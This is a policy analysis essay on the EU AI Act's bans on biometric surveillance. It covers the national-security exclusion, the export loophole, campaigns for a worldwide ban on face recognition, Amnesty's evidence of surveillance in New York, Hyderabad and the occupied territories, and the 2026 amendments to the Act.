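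Investigate Europe traced the exclusion of security and defence from the Act through more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. On 18 November 2022 the French representative insisted that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. A source in Parliament said that the fight over the exclusion was one of the toughest in the negotiations and that their side had lost it.

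Senior police officers also lobbied through the European Clearing Board, an informal group that took credit for "important changes" in the Council's position, including on remote biometrics and the public register, according to a document that Jones and Lanneau obtained. The minutes show that the exclusion was deliberate. But governments are entitled to defend their security powers, and lobbying doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

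### Could a government use it against protesters?

An interior ministry could classify a protest movement as a threat to national security, then set up cameras and face recognition solely for national security purposes. If the classification held, neither the ban on live identification nor the safeguards for its exceptions would apply. The Slovenian group Danes je nov dan warned of this in *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), a guest article for EDRi. Investigate Europe wrote that police with national security concerns could now "freely" target climate demonstrations.

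Neither names a government that has relied on Article 2(3) in this way. The text permits it, but no one has yet documented a case. Hungary relied on its law on petty offences when it threatened to identify people at Budapest Pride. Investigate Europe mentions the AI video surveillance that France introduced for the 2024 Olympics, but France did so under a special law that barred face recognition.

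Defenders of the exclusion cite the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. Danes je nov dan answers that the treaty doesn't require a complete exclusion, and the EU's Court of Justice has taken a similar line. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that citing national security was not enough to exempt France from EU privacy law when it made telecoms companies store their customers' data. The Court tied the term to activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. In 2022 it added that even serious crime is not equivalent to a threat to national security, so a climate march that blocks a road would be unlikely to qualify.

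Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the exclusion goes against the Court's rulings of 2020 and 2022. That may overstate the rulings. The Court was interpreting a directive that put duties on telecoms companies, and it distinguished this from surveillance that a state carries out by itself. EU lawmakers can also choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. The rulings give judges good grounds to read Article 2(3) narrowly, but they probably don't make it unlawful.

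The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 narrow the gap somewhat on paper. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that they define "national security", which the Act does not. A lawyer can use the definition to argue that routine policing falls outside the exclusion. But the guidelines are non-binding and cannot add an approval procedure that the Act lacks, so a government still makes the first judgement alone on whether the exclusion applies.

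Other law still applies to uses the Act exempts. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that it is "not correct" to treat whatever the Act exempts as allowed, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects them, and it has no general exemption for national security. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights when police used face recognition to identify and arrest him. EU data protection law is less help, because the GDPR doesn't cover a state's own national-security activities either.

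European Civic Forum exaggerates in calling the national security exclusion a "rights-free zone". Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussels made a better point when she told Investigate Europe that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. The exclusion removes the checks that would have come before the violation, and someone whom an intelligence service has secretly identified at a march may never know there is anything to complain about.

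### Selling abroad what the EU bans at home

The export gap comes from the Act's definitions. Most of the bans cover "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "use". Article 3 defines the first as supplying a system on the EU market and the second as supplying it for use in the EU. A French company may therefore build software that infers factory workers' emotions and sell it to a factory outside the EU, although no employer in France could legally use it. A company that operates such a system from Europe for a foreign client faces more legal risk, because the Act also covers users established in the EU.

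Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, published during the negotiations, called this a "flagrant double-standard". It cited China's use of surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups, and police use of a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem.

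These cases show that European surveillance technology has reached governments that abuse it. They are weaker evidence of the gap in the Act, because most of these products would be legal to sell in the EU too. Article 5 does not ban the sale of cameras or live identification systems. In their submission on the guidelines, the two coalitions asked the Commission to treat developing live identification for export as prohibited, but there is little support for that reading in the text. A ban on exporting prohibited practices would close a real gap, but it would not cover most of Amnesty's examples.

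EU export controls cover some of the exports that the AI Act's bans do not. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export certain listed products, including tools for intercepting phone calls and breaking into devices. National authorities can also demand a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance products that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and an exporter who knows of such a risk must report it. But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance products as those designed for covert surveillance, which sometimes includes face recognition software but probably not ordinary street cameras.

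A licensing system also leaves the decision to national governments, some of which want their companies to win the contract. Opponents of a stricter rule can argue that buyers would turn to Chinese or American suppliers. That is probably true of cameras and standard face recognition, which many companies sell, so a European ban might do little for the people under surveillance. But it would stop European companies from profiting from practices the EU itself treats as unacceptable, which was Amnesty's main objection to the exports.

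## Does a law with gaps make a bad global minimum?

Instead of the EU's list, the groups want a worldwide ban on biometric surveillance. They called for it in an open letter in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Access Now, Amnesty International and EDRi drafted the letter with Human Rights Watch, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute. More than 170 organisations backed the text that Amnesty International published. By December 2021 the letter had over 200 signatories, including individual experts, from countries as different as Kenya, Myanmar, Russia and Peru, according to Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*.

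### What a worldwide ban would cover

The signatories want governments to outlaw surveillance by face recognition or other remote biometric recognition in public places and in places that people cannot avoid. Their main target is identification, but they would also ban software that follows an unnamed person through a crowd or guesses someone's gender or mood. No public authority would be exempt, and the letter names border and intelligence agencies. Companies would face a slightly narrower ban, on uses that could enable mass or discriminatory surveillance. Police could not obtain results from a company's system, and prosecutors could not use them as evidence.

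The drafters considered a moratorium but rejected it because they thought more research would only confirm the need for a ban. They also argued that no safeguards would be enough, because making the systems more accurate would "only perfect them as instruments of surveillance", the mere presence of the cameras would deter protesters, and the equipment would encourage new uses. They added that the databases usually include people who never freely agreed to be in them.

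The argument about consent is weak against a police watchlist, since nobody expects wanted people to consent to being on one. The argument about deterrence is much stronger because it doesn't depend on police misconduct. The groups also wrote that oversight could never "preclude abuse", but no police power meets that standard, including phone tapping, which most democracies allow with a warrant. To justify a total ban, the groups need to show that face recognition is worse than other police powers or that the promised limits fail in practice.

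### Ban the Scan

Amnesty has collected evidence on the second point through Ban the Scan, its campaign against face recognition. In New York, volunteers tagged the cameras they saw in Google Street View images of road junctions, with three people checking each junction. Amnesty International's *Surveillance city* reported 15,280 cameras in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx in June 2021. Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* later reported more than 25,500 across the whole city.

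Amnesty compared the map with census and police data. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a higher proportion of non-white residents had more cameras. Residents were also more exposed to cameras where police stopped and frisked more people. But the map shows only where police could use face recognition. Crime may also explain part of the pattern. In The Hill, the police department's John Miller defended the stops by citing a rise in shootings and victims who were "overwhelmingly persons of color".

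Amnesty International later got better evidence from police records. Its *USA* (2025) describes more than 2,700 documents that Amnesty and a New York privacy group obtained after a five-year lawsuit. On New Year's Eve 2019, officers used face recognition on two men in Times Square after someone complained that they weren't dancing and that one had shouted into his phone in a "Middle Eastern language". In June 2020 they used it to identify a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" online. Amnesty also found that officers had worked with the US Marshals Service to hire a face recognition company in breach of the department's own policy. *NYPD Bypassed Facial Recognition Ban to ID Pro-Palestinian Student Protester* (Maldonado, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which a fire marshal used the fire department's software to identify a protester for detectives, whose own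 department tightly restricted such searches.

In Hyderabad, Amnesty International and two partner organisations asked local volunteers to map visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods. Assuming that each camera could see at least 30 metres, Amnesty's *India* (2021) put the area under surveillance at 53.7 per cent in Kala Pathar and 62.7 per cent in Kishan Bagh. The second figure seems to be a slip, because the areas Amnesty gives elsewhere work out at 67.2 per cent. Two neighbourhoods cannot represent a whole city. The city was building a control centre that could reportedly handle up to 600,000 cameras. Amnesty's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* adds that Indian authorities had already used face recognition to enforce lockdowns and identify voters, with no law regulating it. The state police replied that the cameras had made the city safer, according to ThePrint's *Amnesty flags CCTV surveillance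 ‘risk’ in Hyderabad*.

Amnesty International (2023) interviewed Palestinian residents in 2022 for its report on Hebron and East Jerusalem, and checked its findings against testimony from Israeli soldiers. The report describes Red Wolf, a system that scans faces at checkpoints. Soldiers can detain or turn back people whom the system flags or doesn't recognise, according to The New Arab's *Israel using AI facial recognition, CCTV to 'entrench apartheid'*. Amnesty also reports that two soldiers said that an app called Blue Wolf ranked units by how many Palestinians they registered, and that commanders gave prizes to the winners. The Israeli military told The Times of Israel that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations".

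Amnesty's research in the three places shows that police promises alone offer little protection. It doesn't show that limits enforced by outsiders would also fail, so it doesn't support Amnesty's broader conclusion that "no safeguards can prevent" the harm. None of the three places had a rule like the AI Act's requirement of independent approval for each live search. Hyderabad had no law limiting facial recognition, and Israel's army was running a military occupation. New York is the most relevant case, because police there had promised limits and evaded them, but those limits were internal policies.

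### Who calls the Act a world standard?

Thierry Breton, the commissioner who negotiated the Act, welcomed the deal of December 2023 by calling the EU a pioneer that understood its role "as global standard setter" (Common Dreams, 2023). He described the restriction on live identification as "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* that such a ban was really "a guidebook" for using the technology.

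Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines make a more modest claim. The campaign, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025) reports that its signatories welcomed the EU law but thought a patchwork of national and EU rules would not be enough. The signatories include Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, two members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website cites the Act's bans as a precedent to build on, but the campaign endorses no particular list. It describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

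The campaign gives mass surveillance as an example of a possible red line, but its organisers report that the same six topics came up at every workshop they held with diplomats and researchers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That list does not include biometric surveillance, so the groups may have more reason to fear that a global agreement will ignore police surveillance than that it will copy the Act's police exceptions.

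EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty are not on the campaign's list of signatories, though a Brazilian research group that signed the 2021 letter is. Their absence doesn't prove that they oppose the campaign.

### What the groups actually said

In *EU*, Amnesty International said the 2023 deal set a "devastating global precedent". The following April it published a more balanced joint scorecard with EDRi, Access Now and others, *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The groups called the partial bans "an important signal" that the EU would draw red lines, but warned that the loopholes implied that some biometric mass surveillance was legitimate. They urged lawmakers elsewhere to learn from the EU's mistakes. EDRi's Ella Jakubowska argued that the Act should not become the global blueprint, according to Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*. In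 Access Now's *The EU AI Act*, Daniel Leufer said that EU officials had "set the lowest bar possible".

These are all objections to the Act as a model law, which other countries would copy along with its exceptions. None of them is an objection to using its list of bans as a baseline, a minimum that every country would accept and any country could exceed. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that contributed to the scorecard, comes closest to opposing this. In a 2024 guide, it advises campaigners to avoid agreements on red lines with wide exceptions for national security or public safety. But it also accepts that bans on the best-known and worst uses "can build the basis for future expansion".

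So the claim that the Act is too weak to be a global baseline is an inference from what the groups wrote. They might well accept a global minimum with stronger bans. Another rights group's paper, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (July 2026), asked governments to make red lines the "minimum common denominator" and named biometric mass surveillance as one of them.

### Do other countries copy the exceptions?

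The argument against the Act as a world standard has three premises:

1. Other countries copy EU laws on technology.
2. They copy the exceptions along with the bans.
3. Copying makes the excepted uses respectable, so police adopt them more widely than they otherwise would.

If all three are true, spreading Article 5 could lead to more police face recognition worldwide than having no such law. But if the last is false, a country that copies the Act still ends up with more limits than before.

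Other countries copied the GDPR, and Brazil's 2018 data protection law resembles it closely. The AI Act's bans have been copied less so far. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, regulates "high-impact" systems but doesn't contain a comparable list of prohibited practices. EU rules also spread when companies find it easier to follow them everywhere, but a rule about what police may do can spread only if another country's legislature adopts it.

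| Text | Rule on identifying people in public | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans live identification by police, with exceptions | Ban applies since February 2025 |
| Brazil's AI bill, Senate version | Bans live identification, with wider exceptions | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; not enacted by September 2025 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No specific ban; countries must consider whether bans are needed | Opened for signature in September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect |
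| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | AI should not be used for mass surveillance | Adopted in 2021; not binding |

Brazil is the groups' best example. Like the AI Act, the Senate's text bans live identification with exceptions for missing people, crime victims and serious threats to life. But it would permit much more than the EU does, because police could also use it to carry out arrest warrants and to catch people in the act of crimes punishable by more than two years in prison. However, police in the city of Salvador were already using live face recognition at the 2019 carnival, so the exceptions may owe more to existing police practice than to the AI Act. Brazil's senators also added to the EU's list of bans. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 essay on the OECD's AI website, points out that their bill would ban autonomous weapons.

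The evidence from the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, is weaker. According to the scorecard, the EU's "worrying precedent" led to the broad national-security exemption in the organisation's AI convention. But the United States, Britain and other countries with large intelligence services also negotiated the convention, and they had their own reasons to want an exemption. The negotiators also did not copy Article 5. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) explains that they agreed only that countries should consider moratoriums or bans on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

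Access Now's Caterina Rodelli told Computer Weekly that EU lawmakers were themselves following the precedent when they voted for new migration and asylum laws in April 2024. But the Commission had proposed the core of those laws in September 2020, before it proposed the AI Act.

Legislators also write such exceptions without the EU's example. San Francisco banned face recognition by city departments in 2019, and cities including Boston and Berkeley soon followed. According to ARTICLE 19, some of the American bans exempt criminal investigations or searches for missing people, and some cities later reversed theirs. These cases show that strict bans can spread too, but also that politicians tend to add exceptions when police object.

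The third premise is the hardest to test because nobody can observe the same country with and without the law. The strongest evidence for it is Italy's decree authorising live searches under the Act's exceptions. But Italy has to apply the Act, so its decree is weak evidence about countries outside the EU, such as Brazil, which can choose what to borrow.

### The case for a weak minimum

The most obvious reply to the groups is that countries can exceed a baseline. EU members can set stricter rules than the AI Act on police identification, and in August 2024 EDRi itself called for national bans on unacceptably risky AI. But ARTICLE 19 warns that permissive regulation can encourage and legitimise the uses it allows. A government under pressure from its police could claim that meeting the international minimum was enough.

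Much would depend on how the minimum is drafted. A treaty could require every country to ban untargeted identification by police, and state that nothing in it authorises any other use. Governments would then have to meet the minimum but could not cite the treaty as approval for exceptions. A country that copies Article 5 as a model law copies its exceptions too, so the groups' objection is much stronger against a model law than against a baseline.

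Another reply is that a weaker ban in many countries may protect more people than a strict ban in a few. In 2021 all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. It has no exceptions for police, but it isn't binding, and members including China and Russia have continued to track people with face recognition. Governments are more willing to accept strict wording that nobody can enforce. A binding ban on scraping faces from the internet would cover far less, but it would help people in countries with no such rule.

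The groups can answer that campaigners have won strict treaties before. The Global Call's organisers cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller states and civil society achieved even though the largest military powers refused to join. That treaty bans anti-personnel mines with no exception for states that feel threatened, but in 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they would leave it. So while governments can fail to strengthen a weak ban, they can also leave a strict one when they feel unsafe.

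Defenders of the exceptions also say that some police uses save lives. The letter's drafters replied that any benefits would "always be vastly outweighed" by the violation of rights, and that police already have enough people and technology. They offered no evidence for either claim, and the parent of an abducted child would reasonably ask for some. ARTICLE 19 has a better answer, which is to make those who want an exception prove that the technology is necessary and that no less intrusive method would work.

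ARTICLE 19 believes that searches for missing children or terrorists fail this test because they require mass surveillance. But unlike the 2021 letter, its test leaves open the possibility that police could one day pass, perhaps with a temporary system that immediately deletes every non-match. A global agreement would probably be easier to reach on ARTICLE 19's terms, because governments could accept the burden of proof without giving up the technology forever.

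### Did the EU's own minimum rise?

A weak minimum is easier to defend if lawmakers later strengthen it. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, are an early test of whether they will. Negotiators agreed on the amendments on 7 May, and the European Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The amendments added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but left the police exceptions for live identification unchanged. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Access Now, Amnesty and six other organisations, the amendments also did not address emotion recognition by police and border authorities, or exports of AI that the EU bans at home.

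Lawmakers postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as policing and migration, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. A company that decides its system in a listed area is not high-risk must still register it, but no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration.

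The results support both sides. ARTICLE 19 had criticised the AI Act for having a closed list of bans, and lawmakers added to it within two years. But the use they banned was one few politicians wanted to defend. Face recognition is a much harder test because police and interior ministries defend it, and the bans in that area haven't changed. The postponements matter a great deal for retrospective identification, because they delay its safeguards, but less for a global baseline, which would consist of bans.

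The groups opposed the amendments from the start. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter* of spring 2026, 40 organisations including EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty asked the EU institutions to reject them and restore the full registration rules. EDRi and others repeated the call in June, despite the two new bans. They supported action against the abuse but thought the ban on intimate images was too broad and might lead companies to remove lawful sexual content. They also objected to adding bans to a package meant to simplify the law. They wanted the EU to use the Act's existing yearly review of prohibited practices, under Article 112, and consult properly.

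In their paper, the organisations called the EU "a champion in a race to the bottom". Yet they spent much of 2026 defending a law they had described as a dangerous precedent two years earlier. The two positions are consistent, since a flawed law can be worth protecting from something worse. But their defence of the law suggests that they consider a weak minimum better than none, at least once it exists.
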